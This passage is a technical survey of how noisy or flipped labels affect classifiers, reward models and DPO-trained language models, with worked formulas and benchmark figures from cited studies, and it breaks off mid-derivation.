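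The 2020 paper therefore adds two robust losses together, one active and one passive. An active loss, such as normalized cross-entropy, contains a term only for the recorded class. A passive loss, such as mean absolute error, also contains terms that push down the probabilities of other classes. The distinction depends on how the formula is written, since mean absolute error simplifies to 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded class. The later *Active Negative Loss* introduces new passive losses, and in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) a single function determines both the active and passive parts.

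None of these losses requires the error rate as an input, but the best value of q, or of α and β, depends on the dataset and its noise, so choosing it requires validation data.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows how often each class is mistaken for each other class, the loss can take this into account. Natarajan and colleagues did this for two classes by constructing a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Let ρ_y be the probability that an example of class y gets the other label, y′. The corrected loss for a recorded label y is

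[(1 − ρ_y′) ℓ(y) − ρ_y ℓ(y′)] / (1 − ρ_y − ρ_y′)

Take the earlier example, in which 30% of cats have the label "dog" and 10% of dogs have the label "cat". Suppose that the network gives a photograph an 80% probability of showing a cat. The ordinary loss is 0.22 for the label "cat" and 1.61 for "dog". The corrected losses are

- for "cat": (0.9 × 0.22 − 0.3 × 1.61)/0.6 = −0.47
- for "dog": (0.7 × 1.61 − 0.1 × 0.22)/0.6 = 1.84

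If the photograph shows a cat, the recorded label is "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. The average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label. If it shows a dog, the average is 1.61, which is also the ordinary loss with the label "dog".

The correction increases the variance of the loss. It divides the difference between the losses for the two labels by 0.6, which raises that difference from 1.39 to 2.31. For a photograph of a cat, the standard deviation of the loss rises from 0.64 to 1.06, so the variance is 2.8 times as high. At a flip rate of 45% for both classes, the correction would make the variance 100 times as high.

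Natarajan and colleagues also propose a simpler correction that weights the two recorded labels differently and requires only one number instead of two error rates. In the example, recorded cats get a weight of 0.6 and recorded dogs 0.4, which moves the cut-off for answering "cat" from 67% back to 50%.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the correction to any number of classes. They put the error rates into a noise matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of class i gets the label j. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of T, which for two classes gives the formula above. Their forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. It uses T to convert the predicted probabilities of the true classes into probabilities of the recorded labels, and then applies cross-entropy:

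−log(T_1y p₁ + T_2y p₂ + … + T_Ky p_K)

In the example, the forward prediction gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 58%. The loss is 0.54 if the label is "cat" and 0.87 if it is "dog". Even if the network assigned a probability of 100% to the photograph showing a cat, the loss for the label "dog" would be only −log 0.3, or 1.2, because 30% of cats have that label.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both corrections lead to the same classifier as clean labels. They behave differently when a network can memorise. The backward loss for the label "cat" includes −0.5 times the loss for "dog", which grows without limit as the network becomes certain of "cat". Memorising the labels can therefore reduce the training loss indefinitely. The forward loss can't fall below zero, but Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network with enough capacity still minimises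 it on a finite training set by predicting every recorded label with certainty, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Estimating the matrix, and getting it wrong

When T is unknown, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy. For each class, they then find an image that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence, and use the network's predicted label probabilities for that image as the class's row of T. This works if every class has unmistakable examples and the network's predictions match the true probabilities of the noisy labels.

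The method can fail when errors outnumber correct labels. If 60% of cats are labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs are labeled "cat", the images with the highest predicted probability of "cat" are dogs, so the estimated matrix swaps the two classes. If the true matrix of error rates is known, a network can still learn which class is which even when most labels of a class are wrong, which is impossible with a loss that relies on the majority.

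A wrong estimate leaves part of the noise in place or overcorrects it. For two classes with a true flip rate ε and an assumed rate a, the average backward-corrected loss is the same as ordinary training with a flip rate of

(ε − a)/(1 − 2a)

Underestimating the noise is safer than overestimating it. If the true rate is 30% and the developer assumes 20%, the result is like training with 17% noise. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 30%, the result is like training with −25% noise, and the average loss falls without limit as the network becomes more confident, even on an infinite dataset.

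Natarajan and colleagues misstated the rates by 0.1 to 0.4 on six datasets with between about 200 and 2,100 examples, and accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates. A mistake about the difference between the classes' rates can matter more. In the example with 30% and 10%, a developer who assumes the average, 20%, for both classes gets the same 67% cut-off as with no correction.

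Accuracy on noisy validation labels can't reveal this mistake, because the uncorrected cut-off matches more of those labels than any other. Patrini and colleagues avoided the problem by using the corrected loss for validation as well.

### Comparisons on CIFAR

Zhang and Sabuncu's 2018 comparison used a 34-layer ResNet. In the class-conditional tests, they replaced labels with those of similar classes on CIFAR-10 and with the next class in the list on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy at a stated noise rate of 40%.

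| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, class-conditional | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 82.3% | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 85.1% | 88.1% | 54.7% | 70.8% |
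| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 83.3% | 83.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% |

These figures come from the epoch with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels, so the gains add to those from early stopping. Generalized cross-entropy beat even forward correction with the true noise matrix under symmetric noise, but it did far worse than that correction under class-conditional noise, because the true matrix contains the pattern of the errors. On CIFAR-100, forward correction with the estimated matrix, which has 10,000 entries, made the network less accurate than no correction.

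Patrini and colleagues tested class-conditional noise rates up to 60%, at which the most common label for some classes is wrong. At that rate on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 17.1% accuracy, the backward correction 36.8% and the forward correction 68.4%, close to the 68.5% for cross-entropy on clean labels. The forward correction fell to 15.9% when the noise matrix was estimated. The backward correction could also lower accuracy at low noise rates. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet reached 83.0% with it and 86.6% without it. They ran each of these experiments only once.

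Wang and colleagues tested an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 80% symmetric noise, its accuracy was 53.8% with symmetric cross-entropy, 40.8% with generalized cross-entropy and 34.8% with plain cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu had reported 64.1% for generalized cross-entropy at the same stated noise rate. They used a larger network and may also have had fewer wrong labels, because they drew replacement labels at random from all the classes, including the correct one, which would make only 72% of all labels wrong.

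In both comparisons, generalized cross-entropy does about three points worse than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-conditional noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that when errors confuse similar classes, the network becomes confident in the wrong labels, so the loss gives them as much weight as correct ones. Symmetric cross-entropy gained two points under this noise, but Wang and colleagues had raised β from 1 to 5 for this condition, and a developer who didn't know the type of noise would have had no reason to do that.

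### Natural errors and pretrained networks

Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping websites, labeled from the surrounding text into 14 classes. About 38% of the labels are wrong, and some pairs of classes, such as knitwear and sweaters, are often confused. Wang and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on it, starting from ImageNet weights. Accuracy was 68.8% with cross-entropy, 69.8% with either generalized cross-entropy or forward correction, and 71.0% with symmetric cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy therefore gained 2.2 points over cross-entropy, compared with 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise.

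Clean labels helped much more than these losses did. Patrini and colleagues trained the same type of pretrained network on only 50,000 correctly labelled clothing photographs and reached 75.2%, more than any of the losses achieved with a million noisy ones. Training first on the noisy labels with forward correction and then on the clean labels raised this to 80.4%. They didn't test ordinary cross-entropy in the first stage, so the result doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

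The newer *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* also includes natural noise in its tests. It gives a general method for making a loss meet the symmetry condition and applies it to generalized cross-entropy, among others. It describes its results against earlier robust losses as promising, a more modest claim than the large gains reported in the first CIFAR experiments. Zhang and Sabuncu expected their loss to work well when the network's predicted probabilities distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. With natural errors, the probabilities often don't, because a sweater mislabeled "knitwear" may look just like the knitwear in the rest of the dataset.

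## Reward models trained on flipped preferences

Random flips make a reward model underestimate how much better one response is than another, usually before they make it prefer the wrong one. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model that fits those labels gives a gap of 1.05. At the same flip rate, a 60% preference becomes 56%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

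### Compressed gaps

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive this compression from the training loss. At a flip rate of ε, the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference equals the recorded one, p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so the fitted gap is

log( p̃ / (1 − p̃) )

The table applies the formula to three preferences.

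| True preference | True gap | Gap with 10% flips | Gap with 20% flips | Gap with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | none | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Flipped labels preserve the order of the responses but shrink large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, a pair in which one response is preferred 60% of the time keeps 59% of its reward gap, while a pair with a 99% preference keeps only 29%. No fitted gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. The researchers confirmed this limit by training on a single pair whose correct label was always the same. The predicted preference settled near 80% with 20% flips and near 60% with 40% flips.

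The table treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives every response one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A leads C by 4.39 points. After 20% of labels are flipped, fitting each pair separately gives gaps of 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C and 1.34 for A over C. No three scores can produce these gaps, because the first two add up to 2.09. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores have gaps of 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64. They keep the order, but the gap between A and C exceeds the limit for a pair fitted separately. Random flips therefore break the Bradley–Terry assumption even in data that originally satisfied it.

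### Accuracy and the size of rewards

With unlimited data, random flips below 50% leave pairwise accuracy unchanged. When data is limited, errors appear first on pairs where the preference is close. Suppose the training set contained 101 comparisons of equivalent pairs, and labelers had a 60% chance of preferring one response. The majority label would favor that response about 98% of the time with the original labels and 89% of the time after 20% flips. If the chance were 90%, the majority would be right almost every time in both cases. Accuracy can therefore stay high while the scores lose much of their range.

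The effect of the narrower score range depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the choice. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, weighted by β. If all gaps shrank by half, the developer could halve β and get the same policy.

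However, no single β can correct uneven compression. Suppose an excellent response and a good one are compared only with the same weak response, which they beat 99% and 90% of the time. The excellent response should score 2.40 points more than the good one. After 20% of the labels are flipped, their leads over the weak response are 1.35 and 1.05, so the difference is only 0.30. The reward model still ranks all three correctly, but it gives a policy little more reward for an excellent response than for a good one.

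### When training widens the gaps

Flipped labels compress the score gaps of a reward model that averages them out, but a model that memorises individual labels can end up with gaps that are too large. Once the model ranks every training pair as recorded, doubling all its scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss further, so the loss does not limit how large the scores grow.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured how large a reward model's mistakes can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on HelpSteer2, a public set of human comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. In the 433 pairs that the model misranked, the worse response outscored the better one by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. A 20-point gap means odds of nearly 500 million to one, whereas a 1% flip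 rate would limit the gap to 4.6 for a pair fitted on its own. Overfitting probably made the model overconfident, although unfamiliar test pairs could also have produced extreme scores.

Their own method misranked 282 pairs, with an average margin of 0.5 points and none above 2.5. The drop in errors is a real improvement in accuracy. The smaller margins are harder to interpret because a penalty in the method keeps all its scores within a narrow range, and a half-point mistake on a narrow scale can be as serious as a larger one on a wide scale.

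### An early allowance for error

One of the first studies to train neural reward models on human comparisons already allowed for wrong labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. A random answer is correct half the time, so this is a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability of a preference becomes

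0.9 σ(gap) + 0.05

which always lies between 5% and 95%. A single label that contradicts the model can then add at most −log 0.05, or 3.0, to the loss. In the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 points adds 10. The allowance also undoes the compression. To fit a recorded preference of 90%, the model needs a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20, because it attributes some of the lost comparisons to random answers. The corrected reward loss in *Unbiased Alignment* has the same form, with an adjustable flip rate.

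Christiano and colleagues judged their method mainly by how well the resulting agents performed, so their results don't show how much the allowance itself improved the reward model.

### Suspect labels in a real dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for labels that were already wrong in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model, and called the average of the ten differences the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the annotator's label.

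To check this measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. The researchers also cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups were equally error-prone, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. About 25% of pairs also have negative strength, but this may be a coincidence.

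The researchers then sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six models worked well, although the one trained on the strongest tenth wasn't the best. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made models trained on them more accurate.

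Part of this result comes from how the pairs were sorted. The weakest pairs are those whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them learns the opposite pattern. This would happen even if the labels recorded a minority's genuine preferences, though GPT-4's judgements suggest that many are mistakes. Training on the weakest tenth alone doesn't show how much those pairs harm a model trained on the full dataset, where correct labels outnumber them.

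Reversing labels is only useful where most of them are wrong. If GPT-4's labels are right, reversing the 500 validation labels with the lowest strength would correct 418 labels and make 82 correct ones wrong, while reversing 500 with a strength near zero would correct 228 and make 272 wrong. Where most of the labels the method finds are wrong, reversing them is better than deleting them because it also adds correct labels to the training set.

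### Flips added at known rates

*Unbiased Alignment* measures the effect of random flips at a known rate. The researchers flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and a collection of Reddit post summaries, and trained reward models on the noisy data. To test a reward model, they had a fine-tuned language model write 20 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. GPT-5 then compared this response with the language model's default output. The table gives the win rates for reward models trained with the ordinary loss.

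| Reward model and data | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by 2 to 8 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 7 to 13. The averaging argument predicts this larger second drop, because flipping 20% of the labels leaves about as much information as 36% of the original dataset, and flipping 40% leaves only about 4%. These shares don't depend on how many labels were wrong to begin with, because the signal factors of the old and new errors multiply. If 25% of the original dialogue labels were wrong, as the ten-model vote suggests, then 35% were wrong after the 20% flip and 45% after the 40% flip.

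The flips must have made the reward models rank some responses wrongly. Compression can't explain the lower win rates, because picking the best of 20 responses depends only on how they are ranked. The Qwen model's 43.9% win rate on dialogues shows that choosing with it was worse than using the default output. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model scored bad responses higher, since a random choice among 20 samples could also lose to the default output more than half the time.

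With 40% of preferences flipped, the Llama model scored about 10 points lower on each dataset than it did with the original labels, and the Qwen model scored 18 to 20 points lower. The Llama model is larger, but the models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a third dataset, but without flipping any preferences.

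### Noise in graded preferences

Some datasets record both which response the annotator preferred and how strongly. HelpSteer2 uses seven grades, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Afsharrad and colleagues designed a reward model for such labels that learns the cut-offs between grades along with the scores. They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels in two ways and measured the reward model's accuracy directly on RewardBench.

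In the first test, moving labels by one grade gave average accuracies from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original labels. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. Moving every label therefore adds no flips. If all labels move in the same direction, the learned cut-offs can move with them.

In the second test, they replaced labels with random ones. If they drew the new labels from all seven grades, three of the seven would reverse a given preference, three would preserve its direction and one would be a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels would then reverse about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% would reverse about 21%, which makes their 50% condition comparable to the 20% flips in *Unbiased Alignment*.

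The paper's main text reports that accuracy at 25% replacement matches the clean result and that some useful learning continues up to 50%. Accuracy at 25% may still have dropped by a few points, since the same passage calls accuracy after one-grade shifts "essentially unchanged" although it fell as low as 80.8%. By the averaging argument, flipping 11% of the labels should reduce accuracy only slightly, because it leaves about as much information as 60% of the labels would provide if they were all correct. The results come from the new method, so they don't show that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be equally robust to the noise.

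### More data and better base models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the value of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then tested each smaller model in two ways, without training a policy. They used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and measured the gold score of the chosen response. They also reweighted the responses in proportion to exp(r/β), which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning.

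In the noisy condition, each label was sampled from the Bradley–Terry probability instead of always marking the response with the higher gold score as better, which changed 33.6% of the labels. This is much milder than flipping 33.6% of labels at random, because the changes fall mostly on near-ties. By Chowdhury and colleagues' definition, these data contain no noise. The true gap between two responses' scores determines the probability of each label, so a reward model with enough data can learn the size of the gap without compressing it, which it couldn't do if the labels always marked the better response.

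With and without this noise, the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 98.9% and 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. These percentages measure how well the formula fits the shape of the curve, so they don't show how much the noise lowered the score. The researchers suggest that more data is needed to see the pattern clearly when labels are noisy. They didn't test their largest reward model, with 4 billion parameters, on noisy labels, so we can't tell from this study whether a larger model makes up for noise.

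If the law also holds for random flips, it suggests that they do less damage in larger datasets. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), flipping 20% of the labels reduces it by about 8% with 600 comparisons and by about 4% with 300,000. Flipping 40% reduces it by 29% and 14%, respectively. The calculation assumes that flips only make the dataset less informative, so it wouldn't hold for a model that memorises them.

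In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on 40,000 and on 400,000 comparisons without adding noise, which provides another way to judge the value of extra data.

| Test set | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
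| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.3% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 68.2% | 75.7% |

Ten times as much data raised the Gemma 2B model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points. By the averaging argument, offsetting a flip rate of about 34% also takes ten times as much data. Starting from Gemma 2 2B, a newer model of about the same size, raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points without any extra comparisons. A better base model can therefore raise a reward model's accuracy more than a larger dataset can, but these results don't show whether a reward model built on a better base also loses less accuracy when labels are wrong.

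Duan and colleagues also trained the older Gemma model on 40,000 pairs with 10 to 40% label noise. At 40% noise, their method, which builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, did up to 16.7% better than the ordinary reward model and about as well as an ordinary reward model trained with 10 to 20% noise. The ordinary model must therefore have lost a good deal of accuracy on at least one test set as noise rose from 10 to 20% up to 40%. If the noise consisted of random flips, the averaging argument predicts a steep decline in this range.

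## Direct preference optimization on flipped preferences

In DPO, the policy's own probabilities act as the reward, so training on a flipped preference directly changes what the model writes. Averaging over correct and flipped labels limits how strongly DPO can favour the better response, just as it compresses a reward model's scores.

### The weight of a flipped pair

Each training pair pushes the policy to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the size of this push is proportional to the gradient weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded preference. The weight is close to 0 when the policy strongly agrees with the label and close to 1 when it strongly disagrees.

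The probability p is σ(z), where z is the margin, the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Suppose that the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.88 in the opposite direction. If 10% of the pairs are flipped, the correct ones contribute 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.11 and the flipped ones 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.09, so they nearly cancel. At a flip rate of ε, the net push towards the better response is

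(1 − ε)(1 − p) − εp = 1 − ε − p

where p is now the probability that the policy gives to the correct preference.

| Margin | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Net push, 10% flips | Net push, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Training starts at a margin of 0, where correct and flipped pairs have equal weight, so the correct majority increases the margin. The gradients from the two groups cancel when p, the policy's implied probability of the correct preference, reaches 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of flipped pairs. This is the same limit as for a reward model's score gaps, and with 10% flips it is a margin of 2.20. Above this margin, the flipped pairs have the stronger effect and reduce it.

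The margin is β times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so a smaller β allows a larger change in the policy at the same margin. With β = 0.5 and 10% flips, DPO can multiply the reference model's ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by at most 81. With 20% flips the limit is 16, and with 40% it is 2.25.

These limits apply if the policy treats similar pairs alike. During the first pass over the data, the policy trains on each flipped pair only once and has little chance to memorise it. On later passes, the flipped pairs have the largest weights. At a margin of 2 with 10% flips, they account for about 65% of the total loss, so most of the remaining reduction in loss comes from fitting them individually. Like a reward model that memorises its labels, the policy can then keep increasing every margin in the recorded direction, whether or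 not the label is correct. Xu and colleagues trained with DPO for only one pass, so their results don't show the effect of further passes.

### From noise rate to win rate

Gao and colleagues measured how much these errors worsen a policy's responses. Their policy was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, which they first fine-tuned either to summarise Reddit posts or to reply in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from this model and split them at random into four pairs. They took the correct labels from the gold reward model, an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL they trained on human comparisons for the same task.

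They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels with each of their three noise generators (random, stochastic and Gaussian), trained the policy with ordinary DPO, and repeated each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds. They then used the gold reward model to compare the trained policy with the policy before DPO.

- Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.
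- Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped.
- At 50%, it fell below 50%, so training did harm.

The paper's abstract gives only the steepest part of this curve, a 30-point drop for a 10-point increase in noise. Xu and colleagues repeat that figure without giving the noise level at which it applies. A developer whose label error rate rises from 15% to 25% shouldn't expect to lose 30 points.

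The averaging argument predicts this steepening, because each further ten points of noise removes a larger share of the information left in the labels. At 45% noise, a dataset is only as informative as a clean one 1% of its size, but that can still be enough if the dataset is large. The summarisation training set has 93,000 entries, so if Gao and colleagues made four pairs from each, they had about 370,000 pairs, equivalent to roughly 3,700 clean ones at 45% noise.

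At 50% noise, the labels contain no information, and the average DPO loss is lowest when the policy doesn't change from its starting point. A finite dataset still contains accidental patterns, and learning them probably made the responses worse. The win-rate formula also counts ties as losses, which could lower the result slightly if both policies sometimes wrote the same response.

### Regularisation and filtering

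Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by increasing β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This generally didn't help, and it sometimes made the results worse, as with random noise in the summarisation task. The penalty limits the policy's response to both correct and flipped labels, and it doesn't change their proportions. Higher dropout rates significantly harmed the results. Dropout had slowed memorisation in Arpit and colleagues' image classifiers, so its failure here may mean memorisation caused little of the damage, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

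Removing uncertain pairs worked better for stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly flip near-ties. The researchers used the gold scores to calculate how confidently the Bradley–Terry model would predict each preference, and discarded pairs below a threshold. An 80% threshold, which keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.39, removed more than half of the data but raised the win rate at every noise rate for both types. It didn't help with random noise because the remaining pairs were just as likely to be wrong. A 99% threshold left too little data and lowered the win rate for all three types. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the confidence from an imperfect reward model, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

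### Why three kinds of noise did equal harm

The three generators lowered the win rate by similar amounts at the same noise rate, although they flip different pairs. The table shows the chance of a flip on the summarisation task when the overall noise rate is 20%, calculated from the settings Gao and colleagues report.

| Generator | Gold scores differ by 0.5 | Gold scores differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|
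| Random | 20% | 20% |
| Stochastic | 36% | 3% |
| Gaussian | 41% | 9% |

None of the generators flips labels in favour of a particular kind of response, such as long or flattering answers, except where the gold scores already differ. The better response also wins most comparisons at every score difference, so the errors slow learning without giving the policy a consistent wrong rule to learn.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between stochastic and random noise, but with 5 to 10 seeds per condition they could have missed a small one. Stochastic noise might do less harm because confusing two nearly equal responses does little damage.

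The paper concludes that the noise rate, not the type of noise, determines the result. The experiment supports this only for errors that don't share a direction. The Gaussian noise is meant to represent the errors of reward models, but each response gets a new error, whereas a real reward model may overrate every long answer.

At a temperature of 1, the stochastic generator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Chowdhury and colleagues wouldn't count labels that contradict the gold order as noise. Interpolating between the reported settings puts the share of such labels at about 21% for the summary pairs and 29% for the dialogue pairs.

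### Later measurements at set flip rates

Kong, Xu and colleagues (*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, 2024) and Xu and colleagues trained ordinary DPO as a baseline for their corrected versions. Both used Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's dialogues in which the chosen and rejected responses are unusually easy to tell apart. The table also includes the reward model that Kong and colleagues trained on the same data.

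| Labels flipped | Kong and colleagues, DPO (Llama-2-7B) | Kong and colleagues, reward model (Llama-2-7B) | Xu and colleagues, DPO accuracy (Pythia-1B) | Xu and colleagues, DPO win rate (Pythia-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not reported | not reported | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 92.7% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 86.3% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

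With 40% of preferences flipped, Kong and colleagues' DPO policy scored 33 points lower than their reward model. Part of this gap may come from a difference in what was measured. Kong and colleagues call both figures "reward accuracy", but they describe the DPO figure as the policy's win rate against the chosen responses, and the reward model's figure as the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher.

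DPO's accuracy in both studies is close to the share of correct training labels, which is 90, 80, 70 and 60% in the four noisy conditions. When labels are flipped at random, a policy that averaged over many similar pairs should do much better than this, particularly on such an easy dataset. Kong and colleagues flipped labels at random, so memorisation is a likely explanation. A model that copies the label of a single similar training pair would be right about as often as the labels are, like the one-nearest-neighbour classifier in Drory and colleagues' comparison.

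Xu and colleagues' results probably have a different cause, because their flips weren't random. They calculated a flip probability for each pair from features such as the length of its responses, reversed the label whenever that probability exceeded 80%, and adjusted the rule until it reversed the intended share of pairs. Pairs with the same features were therefore either all flipped or all left unchanged. A policy that learned this rule perfectly would be wrong on about 10% of the clean test pairs after 10% flips and on 40% after 40% flips, which is close to the error rates they observed.

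With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy dropped by 5 points, but the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point, fell from 87% to 34%. Gao and colleagues' policies were still better than their starting point at 45% noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO is more vulnerable when the chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions, as they do in Golden HH. Training on a flipped pair then pushes the policy towards a different style of writing. Gao and colleagues sampled both responses from the policy itself, so a flipped pair only favoured a somewhat worse response that the policy would have written anyway.

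On harder datasets, DPO starts with lower accuracy and has less to lose. Kong and colleagues trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Its accuracy was 66.9% with 10% flips and 52.4% with 40%. On UltraFeedback, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' Pythia model fell from 68.2% without added flips to 51.9% with 40%, but its win rate followed no clear trend as flips increased: 67.0, 60.1, 56.4, 64.7 and 64.4%. The 67.0% comes from training on all 61,100 pairs. For the runs with added flips, the researchers had removed pairs whose two responses had similar ratings, which left 42,400.

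Other losses share this problem with DPO's logistic loss. Kong and colleagues also tested SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, and IPO, which uses a squared loss. With 40% of preferences flipped on Golden HH, SLiC scored 58.6% and IPO scored 61.6%. Both did somewhat better than DPO but far worse than they did with 10% flipped.

### A theory of the curve

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived how accuracy should change with the flip rate for DPO, IPO and SLiC. In their simplified setting, each response is a single token, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, each with a different correct response. The properties of the data that matter most are how tightly each cluster is packed and how large the angle between the clusters is. The analysis covers a limited number of training steps, since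 developers usually stop before the loss approaches zero.

With N training pairs, they prove that the error stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

½ − C √(log N / N)

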